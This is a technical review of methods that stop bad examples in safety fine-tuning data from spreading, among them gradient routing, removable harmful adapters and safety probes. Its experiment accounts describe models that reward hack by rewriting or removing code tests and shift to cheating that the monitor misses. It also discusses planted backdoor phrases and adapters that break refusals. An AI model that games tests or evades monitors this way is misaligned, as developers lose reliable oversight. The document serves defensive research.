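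The researchers then withheld half the labels from a 400-million-parameter model. When the model trained on unlabeled text, the core and every module were active and updated. On the deleted subjects, GRAM reached a compute ratio of 0.60, while filtering reached 0.85. LoRA adapters trained on top of a filtered model also reached 0.85, because the base model had already trained on the unlabeled virology text. GRAM's score on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99.

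GRAM modules also combine better than separately trained LoRA adapters. With all four modules on, the model predicted virology as well as with the virology module alone, even though it had never trained with all four on. Adding four LoRA adapters together made predictions worse in every subject. The researchers do not know why. If a developer trains one adapter per data supplier, adapters that work well alone may therefore interfere with one another when combined.

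GRAM isolates knowledge from pretraining, not safety behavior. Deleting a virology module reduces the model's knowledge of virology but does not train it to refuse anything. Roland and colleagues did not test whether the separation survives later instruction or safety training, and Anthropic has not used the method in its production models.

### GRAFT: one adapter to keep and one to delete

GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine-tuning) is much closer to the problem of contaminated safety data, because it works on an already trained model and targets behavior. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) designed it to prevent reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by cheating, for example by rewriting the test that checks its code.

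The developer freezes the base weights and adds two adapters of equal size to the feed-forward part of every layer, which then computes

MLP(x) + g_R(x) + g_F(x)

g_R is the adapter that the developer will keep and g_F is the one to delete. A monitor, which may be a simple program or another model, flags some of the examples that show cheating. The flags determine which adapter learns from each example.

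| Example | Adapters switched on | Update to the retained adapter | Update to the deleted adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Both | None | Double |
| Not flagged | Both | Normal | Normal |
| Anchor | Retained only | Normal | None |

Doubling the deleted adapter's update keeps the total amount of learning the same. Suppose a normal update on a cheating example would raise the model's tendency to cheat by 0.1 through each adapter. If the example is flagged, the retained adapter contributes nothing and the deleted adapter contributes 0.2, so the complete model learns to cheat as fast as it would without routing. Without the doubling, the model would learn flagged cheating more slowly than unflagged cheating and would gradually shift to kinds of cheating that the monitor misses.

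The optimizer also needs a small change. Adam, the usual choice, divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, which would largely cancel the masking and doubling. Ward and colleagues therefore calculate that size as if there had been no routing.

Anchor updates prepare the retained adapter to work alone. In reinforcement learning, where a model generates its own answers and training favors those with high rewards, the anchors ideally come from a separate task that offers no way to cheat. For fine-tuning on a fixed dataset, the researchers used a random 1% of the unflagged examples as anchors. A few bad anchors matter less with a fixed dataset because the model cannot add more cheating examples to it.

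The adapters in GRAFT are small neural networks with their own hidden neurons, not LoRA adapters. Two LoRA adapters on the same matrix W produce W + Δ₁ + Δ₂, and if Δ₁ and Δ₂ could take any values, an unflagged example would change both identically. Low rank weakens this effect, but Ward and colleagues still found that LoRA separated the behaviors less well. Roland and colleagues had found no such difference when they built GRAM modules out of LoRA adapters. The results probably differ because GRAM's labeled examples rarely train two modules at once, while most examples in GRAFT train both adapters.

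### Results in two Qwen models

The first large experiment used Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, and a number puzzle. The model had to reach a target using each number in a list once, and return both a solution and code to test it. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by removing the check that each number appears once, or by substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor flagged every always-passing test and nothing else.

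Penalizing flagged answers taught the model to stop using always-passing tests, but the model began removing the check instead, on about 26% of attempts. A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no cheating. Cloud and colleagues had found something similar in a small grid game, where a penalty taught the player to avoid the wrong squares only when it was being observed.

With GRAFT, the model replaced the test on up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were on. After the researchers deleted one adapter, the model cheated by any method on 1.6% of attempts, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning, and solved roughly 16 percentage points more puzzles than at the start. Deletion alone does not explain the result, because when both adapters learned from every example, the model still cheated on about 22% of attempts after the researchers deleted one. These figures average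 eight GRAFT runs and three runs of each alternative.

GRAFT's advantage was smaller in an easier version of the task, where only half the puzzles allowed cheating. Inoculation prompting (telling the model to cheat during training and removing the instruction afterward) did just as well in that version.

Ward and colleagues also checked whether cheating carried over from the puzzles to other programming problems, which is the closest they came to measuring spread. On one set of problems, the original model cheated 11.5% of the time, the model with both adapters 39.6%, and the model after deletion 9.9%. However, when they changed the prompt format more, the cheating mostly failed to carry over even before deletion.

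The second large test, on Qwen3-32B, resembles contaminated safety fine-tuning more closely because the dataset was fixed. It contained records of AI agents completing programming tasks, half of which showed reward hacking. The researchers flagged a random fifth of the hacking records, or 10% of all the data. About 44% of the unflagged records also showed hacking. The researchers gave the trained model 99 new tasks, with a prompt that told it to find a way to cheat.

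The GRAFT model cheated on none of them. A model trained on perfectly filtered data and the untrained model each cheated on about 30%, and GRAFT without routing cheated on about 80%. GRAFT also produced as many correct solutions as the model trained on filtered data. Surprisingly, a method with a fifth of the labels did better than one with all of them. One possible explanation is that the deleted adapter pushed strongly toward cheating during training, so the retained adapter had to push the other way to fit the honest records. Deleting the first adapter would then leave only the push toward honesty.

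The researchers trained each model only once, so another run could give a different result. Even for this one model, zero out of 99 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. Without the prompt, most methods cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, so there was little room for GRAFT to do better. GRAFT without routing also cheated this rarely, and it solved more tasks correctly. Ward and colleagues point out that a model that ignores an instruction to look for cheats may be failing to follow a legitimate request, so they treat the result only as evidence that GRAFT can suppress a tendency.

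### Why unlabeled bad examples might do less harm

In the Qwen3-32B experiment, four-fifths of the bad records could change the retained adapter, yet they seem to have done little damage. Ward and colleagues suggest two reasons that could apply to a fixed dataset.

One reason to send suspect examples to parameters that are later deleted is inoculation. A model learns less from an answer to which it already gives a high probability. When there are two possible answers, training pushes the model toward the one in the data with strength 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that answer. If the model gives a bad answer a 10% chance, the push is 0.9. If the adapter that will be deleted has already raised that chance to 90%, the push is only 0.1, and the retained adapter learns correspondingly less.

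The other effect is absorption, in which a larger share of each push goes to the deleted adapter. Once that adapter has features for cheating, strengthening them may be an easier way to fit a new cheating example than building similar features in the retained adapter. Both effects could occur together. If inoculation cut the push to a ninth and absorption cut the retained adapter's share from a half to a quarter, the retained adapter would learn one-eighteenth as much.

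Cloud and colleagues proposed that the reserved parameters reduce the model's error on related unlabeled examples, which leaves less for the other parameters to learn. They coined the term "absorption" for this idea, which is broader than what Ward and colleagues call inoculation and includes it. Absorption is consistent with the failure of a rival design that used one set of neurons for forest stories and another for everything else. The two sets never processed the same text, so the forest neurons could not reduce the error on an unlabeled forest story, and the other neurons learned it. Deleting the forest neurons then removed nothing useful unless every forest story was labeled.

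Another possible explanation is that, in reinforcement learning, a model that already earns high rewards from one kind of cheating gains little from discovering another. This probably explains much of the Qwen3-8B result, because the kinds of cheating that the monitor missed never became common during training. It cannot explain the Qwen3-32B result, because that model's behavior did not determine its training examples.

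The evidence for absorption in the narrower sense is weak. The best support comes from Shilov and colleagues, who fed Spanish stories to their bilingual model with the masks off and found that the reserved parameters received much larger updates, relative to their size, than the other parameters. But this model had trained with perfect labels, and the other parameters received updates of similar size from Spanish and English. Ward and colleagues looked for the same pattern in exploratory tests on small models and did not find a strong separation. Good and bad answers to the same question have far more in common than English and Spanish do, so the difference between the two results is not surprising.

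Ward and colleagues also compared GRAFT with an inoculation adapter, which learns the bad behavior first and stays frozen while the retained adapter trains. GRAFT did better on the Qwen3-32B data. This suggests that inoculation by a fixed adapter does not fully explain GRAFT's effect, but one training run per method is weak evidence for choosing between the two designs. GRAFT could also have done better because its deleted adapter keeps learning, which would strengthen the inoculation without any absorption.

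### Lost skills and labels that miss the wrong examples

Gradient routing can delete good behavior along with bad. Unflagged examples update both adapters, so some of what good examples teach ends up in the adapter the developer deletes. Ward and colleagues trained a 135-million-parameter model on six simple tasks and found that GRAFT often performed worse on the intended task than a penalty did. Without anchor updates, performance fell almost to zero on two of the six tasks, but leaving them out made no significant difference on the Qwen3-8B puzzles.

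Reinforcement learning can also fail if the model always tries to cheat. In one version of a sorting task, the model tried to cheat on every prompt, even those where cheating earned nothing, so the retained adapter had no honest answers to learn from. A fixed dataset avoids this problem because it always contains good examples.

GRAFT can still reduce cheating when the monitor flags only a small share of it. In the six simple tasks, the researchers lowered the share of detectable cheating that the monitor flagged from 100% to 10%, choosing the flagged examples at random. Models trained with GRAFT cheated less than models trained with the penalty at every flagging rate, and even at 10% they often cheated much less than an untreated model.

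Which examples the monitor misses can matter more. In an addition task, the model could earn extra reward by adding words such as "indeed" and "actually" to its answers. The monitor flagged answers with "indeed" and missed those with only the other words. GRAFT prevented both kinds of cheating. When the researchers reversed the monitor, so that it missed "indeed" and caught the rest, the model cheated about 60% of the time even after deletion. Reversing the monitor did little harm in two other tasks, where it still caught a substantial share of the cheating.

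This is a serious concern for safety data, because reviewers tend to miss the subtle errors. If the deleted adapter learns only crude harm, it may do nothing to weaken what the model learns from the subtle examples. The experiments with the best results for routing, including the bilingual stories, the half-labeled GRAM test and the Qwen3-32B experiment, all withheld labels at random. The Wikipedia experiment did not withhold them at random, but it concerned knowledge of biology. Roland and colleagues list non-random label errors among the questions they most want studied.

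### Ten flagged examples out of fifty

In the illustrative case, suppose a reviewer flags 10 of the 50 answers that help with forged prescriptions, the same proportion as in the Qwen3-32B experiment. Filtering would remove those 10 and leave 40 bad examples among 990, so their share of the data would fall only from 5% to 4%.

With GRAFT, the 10 flagged examples would update only the deleted adapter, at double strength. About 10 of the other 990 would serve as anchors, and the remaining 980 would update both adapters. The remaining harm then depends on how much the retained adapter learns from the 40 bad examples the reviewer missed. As a rough guide, suppose the spread is proportional to the number of bad examples, so that 50 cause the invented spread of 10 points.

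| Leakage from the 40 missed examples | Equivalent number of bad examples | Residue |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, the top of the range in the bilingual test | 0.8 | 0.16 points |
| 37.5% | 15 | 3 points |
| 100%, as with filtering | 40 | 8 points |

The middle row corresponds to the residue of 3 points in the original illustration. The true figure could easily be higher. The bilingual model learned what belonged in its reserved parameters from hundreds of millions of labeled tokens, and flagged records made up 10% of the data in the Qwen3-32B experiment, compared with 1% here. Ten examples may be too few for the deleted adapter to learn the bad behavior well before the retained adapter learns it from the other 40.

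Two features of the case favor routing. All 50 bad examples concern the same subject, so the 10 the reviewer caught probably resemble the 40 they missed. And if an attacker put the same odd phrase into all 50, the deleted adapter could learn to associate that phrase with helping, which would weaken what the retained adapter learns from the 40 missed examples. An attacker who expected this could put one phrase in a set of examples that is much easier to catch and a different phrase in the others. None of these studies tested routing against a planted backdoor.

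The developer would also have to check that the model still refuses. Most of the 950 good refusals update both adapters, so deletion removes part of what the model learned from them. This matters most if the starting model was a raw pretrained one. Choosing the anchors at random is risky in such a small dataset, because there is about a one in three chance that at least one of the 10 is a bad example, which would then train the retained adapter alone. The developer could instead spend an afternoon checking 100 refusals by hand and use those as anchors, which would give the retained adapter ten times as many examples of refusing without the other adapter.

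## The case for a temporary harmful adapter during training

A related design needs no labels on the contaminated data, whereas GRAFT needs a monitor that flags at least some of the bad examples. The developer trains an adapter to produce harmful answers, attaches it to the model and freezes it. The developer then trains other parameters on the full dataset, including the bad examples, and removes the adapter afterward. Because the adapter already makes the harmful answers likely, the bad examples change the other parameters very little. This inoculation effect may also help GRAFT.

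### Why the bad examples lose their effect

At each position in an answer, the model gives every token v a score z_v and converts the scores into probabilities p_v. The cross-entropy loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the token that the example contains. *ProFit* (2026) gives the gradient of this loss with respect to the scores:

∂loss/∂z_v = p_v − 1 for the token in the example, and p_v for every other token

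The gradient with respect to the logit of the example's token has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. Suppose a bad example answers a harmful request with a sentence that begins "Sure". A safe model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.05, so the gradient has size 0.95. The harmful adapter raises the probability to 0.95, which reduces the gradient to 0.05.

| Probability of "Sure" | Loss | Size of the gradient |
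|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The push toward "Sure" falls to a nineteenth of its former size. The gradients on the other tokens' scores add up to the same 1 − p, so they shrink too. The gradient on a trainable parameter is the sum of all these gradients, each weighted by the parameter's effect on that token's score. It shrinks roughly in proportion unless the harmful adapter also makes those effects much larger. Researchers call this shrinkage gradient saturation. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which tokens the model is unsure of produce disproportionately large gradients and tend to dominate fine-tuning on small datasets.

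Saturation happens token by token. An adapter trained on assorted harmful answers can make "Sure" likely, but it cannot predict which drug appears in a particular forged prescription. The other parameters can still learn such details, but they mostly fail to learn the willingness to comply, which probably depends heavily on the first few words.

The calculation also leaves out the optimizer. If every example were harmful, Adam's scaling would cancel much of the reduction. In a mixed dataset, the good examples keep the typical gradient large, which preserves the reduction.

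### Security vectors

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models*, introduced the design under the name "security vectors". It has three stages:

1. Train a LoRA adapter on harmful answers while the model's own weights stay frozen. The researchers used 100 examples and 30 passes through them. They then trained the adapter further while also moving the model's weights toward the harmful answers, so that it would keep working as those weights changed.
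2. Attach the adapter, freeze it, and fine-tune the model's own weights on the new data.
3. Switch the adapter off.

The second stage fine-tunes all the base weights, so removing the adapter does not restore the original model. The protection depends entirely on how little those weights learned from the bad examples.

The temporary adapter was very effective in tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The researchers fine-tuned the model on purely harmful data and had GPT-3.5 rate its answers to three sets of harmful requests. The table shows the average share of answers that received the worst possible rating.

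| Training data | Ordinary fine-tuning | With security vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 23% | 0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 47% | 0% |
| 1,000 harmful examples | 55% | 0% |
| 10 examples of absolute obedience | 60% | 0% |

The obedience examples contain no harmful content and teach the model to call itself "AOA", an absolutely obedient agent. After training with security vectors, the model called itself AOA but still refused to explain shoplifting. It also matched an ordinary model at learning a new task, reproducing the details of 100 invented people in a set format, even when the data included 1,000 harmful examples.

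Even with security vectors, fine-tuning on the 1,000 harmful examples lowered accuracy on school math problems from 22.2% to 20.5%, compared with 19.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. The test was easier than a real case because the examples for the adapter and the later harmful examples came from the same collection, though they did not overlap.

The protection weakened when the researchers fine-tuned at five times the learning rate they had used to train the adapter, but harmfulness stayed well below the level after ordinary fine-tuning. A new adapter trained at the higher rate restored the protection. This check used only 20 harmful requests.

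### Buffer-and-Reinforce

Ham, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak to Protect*, added a second, safety-promoting adapter and presented the combination at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They had in mind a company that fine-tunes a safe model on data its customers upload, without knowing whether that data is clean. Their method, Buffer-and-Reinforce, uses three LoRA adapters:

1. The company trains a harmful adapter on 5,000 harmful requests with harmful answers.
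2. With that adapter attached and frozen, the company trains a safety adapter on 2,500 refusals of harmful requests and 2,500 helpful answers to ordinary ones.
3. For each customer, the company attaches the frozen harmful adapter and trains a new user adapter on the customer's data.
4. The company removes the harmful adapter and merges the other two into the model.

The first two stages take about 30 minutes on one A100 data-center chip, and the company does them only once. Training on a customer's data then takes about four minutes, the same as ordinary fine-tuning.

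The merged weights are

W_final = W_base + ½[W_U + (I − αQQᵀ)W_R]

W_U is the user adapter's update and W_R is the safety adapter's. The columns of Q span the output directions that the user adapter changes, so QQᵀW_R is the part of the safety update that could interfere with the customer's task. With α = 0.1, the formula removes a tenth of that part. If the safety adapter changes an output by (3, 4) and the user adapter changes only the first coordinate, the formula reduces the safety change to (2.7, 4) before the averaging.

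Ham and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples that mixed school math problems with harmful answers from BeaverTails. A classifier judged each model's answers to BeaverTails test requests, and the harmful score is the percentage it judged harmful. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 19.2. Every method in the table, including ordinary fine-tuning, trained LoRA adapters.

| Method | 0% harmful data | 10% | 30% | 50% | 100% | Math accuracy at 10% |
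|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.0 | 75.2 | 79.1 | 80.7 | 81.0 | 69.0 |
| 100 safety examples mixed in | 7.9 | 19.6 | 50.5 | 66.3 | 74.0 | 69.4 |
| Safe LoRA | 20.0 | 26.6 | 31.7 | 41.6 | 53.2 | 73.3 |
| Penalty on changes to internal activations | 16.6 | 16.4 | 16.5 | 16.9 | 17.6 | 74.1 |
| Security vectors | 24.3 | 22.1 | 22.8 | 25.3 | 23.9 | 71.3 |
| Buffer-and-Reinforce | 8.7 | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.8 | 76.6 |

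Security vectors kept the score near its starting value at every dose. In both this study and the one by Zhou and colleagues, the method left the model about as safe as it was before fine-tuning. The scores here look much worse than the 0% that Zhou and colleagues reported, but the two studies used different starting models, requests and judges.

The activation penalty did slightly better than security vectors without using a harmful adapter, but it was unreliable across models. On Qwen3-4B at a 10% dose, it scored 71.0, almost the same as ordinary fine-tuning (72.2), while security vectors scored 16.9 and Buffer-and-Reinforce scored 5.5.

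The improvement from about 20 to about 8 comes from the safety adapter. Ham and colleagues tested the components separately at a 10% dose, with one training run per combination.

| Harmful adapter during training | Safety adapter afterward | Harmful score | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 75.2 | 68.4 |
| Yes | No | 18.0 | 75.4 |
| No | Yes, simple merge | 9.6 | 67.3 |
| No | Yes, overlap reduced | 21.8 | 56.6 |
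| Yes | Yes, simple merge | 4.7 | 74.0 |
| Yes | Yes, overlap reduced | 8.4 | 77.5 |

The removable adapter alone lowered the score from 75.2 to 18.0, slightly below the untuned model's score. When the researchers repeated this test on clean data, the score was 17.8. Replacing a tenth of the data with harmful answers therefore added only 0.2 points, compared with about 43 under ordinary fine-tuning. This is strong evidence that the user adapter learned almost no general willingness to comply.

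Without the removable adapter, the user adapter would still contain whatever it had learned from the bad examples, and math accuracy would be lower. The merging formula would also work badly, probably because it protects the harmful part of the user adapter as if it were part of the customer's task. A developer who cared only about the harmful score could still skip the removable adapter, because the safety adapter alone brought the score to 9.6.

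Ham and colleagues also measured the gradients directly. They gave the model extra safety training to find a "safety direction" in the weights, then calculated how strongly the gradients from new data opposed it. In the ordinary safe model, the gradients from both harmful answers and math problems opposed the safety direction. With the harmful adapter attached, this opposition was close to zero for both, while the overall gradient from math problems stayed about as large. This fits the saturation account and may also explain why the harmful adapter helped on clean data, where ordinary fine-tuning had raised the harmful score to 33.0. However, they measured only the starting point of training and only the first half of the layers, where the contrast was largest.

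### Inoculation adapters

A fixed vector can also supply the bad behavior during training, in place of an adapter. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Persona vectors* describes adding such a vector to the model's internal activations to steer it toward a bad trait, then removing the vector after training. Anthropic compares this technique, called preventative steering, to a vaccine. Ward and colleagues tested it in their number-puzzle experiment and found that it reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

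In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) returned to adapters to tackle a harder problem. In the earlier studies, harmful answers and useful ones were separate examples. Riché and colleagues put a useful trait and a bad trait into the same answers, so filtering out examples could not separate them, and tried to teach only the useful one.

One of their nine setups used dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The useful trait was answering in French, and the bad one was emergent misalignment. The training had three stages:

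1. Train an inoculation adapter on 5,000 ordinary English chats whose answers another model had rewritten to be blatantly misaligned.
2. Attach that adapter, freeze it, and train a task adapter on the French sports advice.
3. Discard the inoculation adapter and test the model on unrelated questions.

The other setups paired useful traits, such as citing academic sources, with bad ones, such as hate speech and sycophancy. Some of the "bad" traits were harmless stand-ins, such as a poetic style and writing in capitals. The models came from five families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2) and had between 7 and 70 billion parameters.

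On average, the inoculation adapter suppressed the bad trait more strongly than four alternatives: preventative steering, inoculation prompting, removing the bad concept from the model's activations, and a penalty for drifting from the original model. But the results varied widely between setups, and the confidence intervals on the averages are too wide to say how large the advantage is. Three of the nine setups used traits chosen because prompts fail to elicit them, which put inoculation prompting at a disadvantage. The rival methods also had an advantage, because in many setups the researchers picked the best of several versions of them, while they used the first inoculation adapter they trained.

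Two controls tested whether the adapter has to be trained on the bad trait. A frozen adapter with random weights of the same overall size did no better than ordinary training. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait, such as writing in capitals when the bad trait was emergent misalignment, reduced the bad trait somewhat, but much less than one trained on the bad trait, and it also reduced the useful trait. The task adapter may have learned both traits in a form that works only when the other adapter is present, so removing that adapter weakens both. Some of the matching adapter's effect could have the same cause, but the gap between the two adapters shows that saturation, or something else specific to the bad trait, accounts for most of the benefit. In most setups, training also began at a lower loss with the inoculation adapter attached, as the saturation account predicts.

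The most surprising result involved a skill the model lacked, writing in a letter-shifting cipher. Riché and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 French answers with every word encoded in the cipher. After ordinary training, the model began to write in the cipher. With an inoculation adapter that could already write in the cipher, the task adapter learned French without reliably learning the cipher, even though its training data contained no unencoded French.

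### Gates that keep more of the useful training

The plain inoculation adapter kept less of the useful trait than inoculation prompting or preventative steering did. Riché and colleagues therefore added gates, small trainable functions that turn the inoculation adapter up or down for each token. For an input x, a gate computes

g(x) = σ(Wx + b)

where σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1. The result has one number for each of the adapter's r ranks, and the adapter contributes B(g(x) ⊙ Ax) in place of BAx, where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Every gate starts half open and learns 30 times as fast as the task adapter, so that it can settle before the task adapter has learned much.

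A second version also multiplies the task adapter by 1 − g(x). If the gate is 0.9 on a harmful passage, the inoculation adapter works at 90% strength and the task adapter at 10%. This cuts the task adapter's gradient to a tenth, in addition to any reduction from saturation. If the gate is 0.1 on a harmless passage, the task adapter works at 90% strength and learns almost normally.

| Version | Useful trait retained | Bad trait suppressed |
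|---|---|---|
| Plain inoculation adapter | Less than with inoculation prompting or preventative steering | Most strongly |
| Gate on the inoculation adapter | About as much as with preventative steering | More strongly than with preventative steering |
| Gates on both adapters | About as much as with ordinary training | About as strongly as with preventative steering |

No version was best on both measures. The version with gates on both adapters also produced less coherent answers and left more hidden triggers than the plain version.

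### What the design costs

The loss of useful traits could be worse than those averages suggest. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) tested a plain inoculation adapter on three newer models of 27 to 32 billion parameters. The data combined reckless sports advice with a useful trait, historical background, which the adapter erased. Africa and Holmes were comparing the adapter with their own method, but they trained each model three times, and others have also found a loss.

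Ham and colleagues found the opposite, with math accuracy rising from 68.4% to 75.4% when they used the harmful adapter alone. The difference probably comes from the data. A solution to a math problem has little in common with a harmful answer, so the harmful adapter leaves most of the math for the task adapter to learn. When both traits appear in the same answer, the task adapter learns the useful one while the model is behaving badly, and the model may not show that trait once the bad behavior is gone. An inoculation adapter can also learn useful skills. When Riché and colleagues worked with a raw pretrained model, they first had to add a separate adapter for following instructions. Otherwise the inoculation adapter would have learned that skill too, and the developer would have discarded it along with the bad trait.

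The developer also needs examples of the harm before training starts, but these don't have to match the contaminated data closely. Riché and colleagues found that adapters trained on unrelated chats worked about as well as those trained on the same questions as the task data. Ham and colleagues got a final harmful score of 8.4 with their usual source of harmful examples and 13.5 with examples from BeaverTails, even though BeaverTails also supplied the contamination. They attribute the gap to how thoroughly each adapter broke the model's refusals.

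A weak harmful adapter gives weak protection. When Ham and colleagues trained their two adapters on only 100 examples each, the model with the harmful adapter attached had a harmful score of 23.8, and the final score was 20.8. With 500 examples per adapter, the scores were 84.1 and 11.0. Zhou and colleagues had succeeded with 100 examples, but they trained for 30 epochs instead of three and used a learning rate 100 times as high. Before using a harmful adapter, a developer can check its strength by attaching it and measuring how often the model complies with harmful requests. Future models that resist harmful training may need more examples, and Ham and colleagues tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters.

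An adapter that teaches compliance with crude harmful requests may not protect against every kind of bad example. Subtly wrong medical advice, for instance, answers a legitimate question, so an adapter that removes refusals might not make the wrong advice more likely. The unrelated-trait control suggests that protection would then be weak. A developer who does not know what kind of harm is in the data could train the adapter on several kinds, but this might also suppress more of the useful traits.

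Keeping a harmful adapter is a security risk. Attaching it raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's harmful score from 19.2 to 88.2, and Ham and colleagues say the company must control access to it. The added risk is small for a model with public weights, because anyone can train a similar adapter in minutes. For a private model, a thief would also need the weights, but an employee or a software error could attach the adapter to a running system. Deleting the adapter after each training run would remove the risk, but the company would have to train it again for the next run.

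The design is also a poor fit for reinforcement learning, because a harmful adapter would make the model generate more harmful training answers. Safety fine-tuning on a fixed dataset avoids this problem, because the adapter cannot change the examples. Kohonen argues in *Vili Kohonen's Shortform* that inoculation should not be used against reward hacking at all, although he co-authored the inoculation adapter study. He sees it as a way to stop bad training data from having broader effects.

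### Fifty bad examples without labels

In the illustrative case, the developer would train a harmful adapter on a public collection of harmful answers, attach it, train a new adapter on all 1,000 examples, and then remove the harmful one. This would not require finding any of the 50 answers that help with forged prescriptions.

The good examples in this dataset are refusals, which makes it different from the math problems in the experiments. The harmful adapter makes refusals unlikely, so it strengthens what they teach. Suppose a chat model complies with 5% of harmful requests and the harmful adapter raises this to 95%. If each answer is a simple choice between refusing and complying, the total push at the start of training is:

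| | From the 50 bad answers | From the 950 refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Without the harmful adapter | 50 × 0.95 = 47.5 | 950 × 0.05 = 47.5 |
| With the harmful adapter | 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 | 950 × 0.95 = 902.5 |

Without the harmful adapter, the 50 bad answers influence training as much as all 950 refusals combined, because the model has already learned to refuse. With the adapter, the refusals have 361 times as much influence as the bad answers.

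This advantage shrinks during training. As the new adapter learns to refuse, the model begins to refuse requests about forged prescriptions too, so the 50 bad answers train it more strongly to comply. We can work out the end result with log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of complying divided by the probability of refusing. A 5% chance of complying has log-odds of −2.9 and a 95% chance has +2.9, so the harmful adapter adds about 5.9. Suppose training continues until the model gives each example's answer a 95% probability, and that the effects of the two adapters add.

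| | Forged prescriptions | Other harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in the data | Comply | Refuse |
| Change the new adapter learns without the harmful adapter | +5.9 | 0 |
| Change it learns with the harmful adapter | 0 | −5.9 |
| Compliance after the harmful adapter is gone | 5% | Under 0.1% |

Without the harmful adapter, the new adapter mainly learns to comply with requests about forged prescriptions, and the damage spreads when that compliance carries over to other subjects. With the harmful adapter attached, the new adapter mainly learns to refuse. The model would go back to refusing most requests about forged prescriptions, although every example on that subject taught it to comply. The effects of real adapters do not add up this neatly, but Buffer-and-Reinforce's safety adapter also learns its refusals with the harmful adapter attached, and it made the final model safer than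 the original.

Refusal can also carry over to harmless requests. When Ham and colleagues trained their safety adapter only on refusals, the model refused everything. All 1,000 requests in this case are harmful, so the developer should add several hundred ordinary requests with helpful answers and test the finished model for needless refusals.

In the closest experiment, Ham and colleagues fine-tuned on 50 harmful examples and 450 math problems. They measured a harmful score of 61.8 after ordinary fine-tuning, 20.5 with security vectors and 8.5 with Buffer-and-Reinforce. Since security vectors roughly preserved the starting model's safety, the remaining harmful compliance in the 1,000-example case could be close to zero if the developer starts from a safe chat model. Starting from a raw pretrained model is riskier. In the log-odds calculation, the new adapter learns nothing about forged prescriptions,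 so the finished model would answer those requests as the raw model did, perhaps complying with 40% of them.

The same reasoning applies if an attacker put an odd phrase into the 50 requests. The new adapter would learn not to push toward refusal when the phrase appears, and the model would return to its original behavior. Ham and colleagues tested planted triggers in their setting and measured a harmful score of 8.8 with Buffer-and-Reinforce, against 73.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. However, their good examples were not refusals, so the model had no reason to learn the phrase as an exception to refusing, as an attacker would intend here.

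## The case for keeping safety behavior in a separate module

A temporary harmful adapter reduces what the rest of the model learns from bad examples. Developers can also let safety data change only a separate safety module. This module may be a detector that flags harmful requests, or a small network or adapter that changes the model's answer. The base weights stay frozen, so a mislabeled safety example cannot erase the model's knowledge of programming or French, and developers can retrain the module alone.

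The drawback is that all the protection the developer adds depends on the part that learned from the contaminated data.

### Classifier heads and side networks

As a language model reads text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A classifier head, or probe, is a small classifier that reads these numbers and estimates the probability that the text is harmful. The simplest version is

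p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the list of activations, σ again gives a result from 0 to 1, and training can change only w and b. If p exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the answer. Any answer that gets through is exactly what the frozen model would have written.

Researchers first used probes to find out what information a model's activations contain, and later adapted them as safety monitors (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) estimates that a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, several orders of magnitude fewer than a small separate classifier needs. On a fixed set of jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, probes were about as robust as fine-tuned classifiers.

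A side network is a more powerful way to read the base model's activations. It is a much smaller copy of the base model that runs alongside it and takes in the activations of every layer, but sends nothing back. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (Krishna, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compares linear heads and side networks with separate classifiers. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one. In the last column, it is the probability that a classifier scores a random hallucinated summary above a random accurate one.

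| Base model | Classifier | Unsafe requests | Unsafe answers (BeaverTails) | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Small separate model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| | Linear head | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| | Side network | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| | Full-size separate model | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Mistral-7B | Small separate model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| | Linear head | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
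| | Side network | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| | Full-size separate model | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The side network performed nearly as well as a full-size classifier while adding less than 1% to the base model's computation. The linear head was less consistent. It did well on Qwen but was worse than the small separate model at spotting unsafe answers on Mistral.

A side network can also write answers. In that case, the model picks each word from a blend of two sets of scores:

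softmax[λ·z_base + (1 − λ)·z_side]

At λ = 1 the base model alone determines the output, and at λ = 0 the side network does. Krishna and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B, which they picked because it had no explicit safety training. They trained the side network with DPO on HH-RLHF. Answers were poor when λ was low, so they added a second side network as a classifier, which set λ to 0 for requests it flagged as unsafe and left it at 1 for all others.

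| Model | Conversation (MT-Bench) | Knowledge (MMLU) | Harmfulness (StrongREJECT, lower is safer) | Safety (JailbreakBench, higher is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
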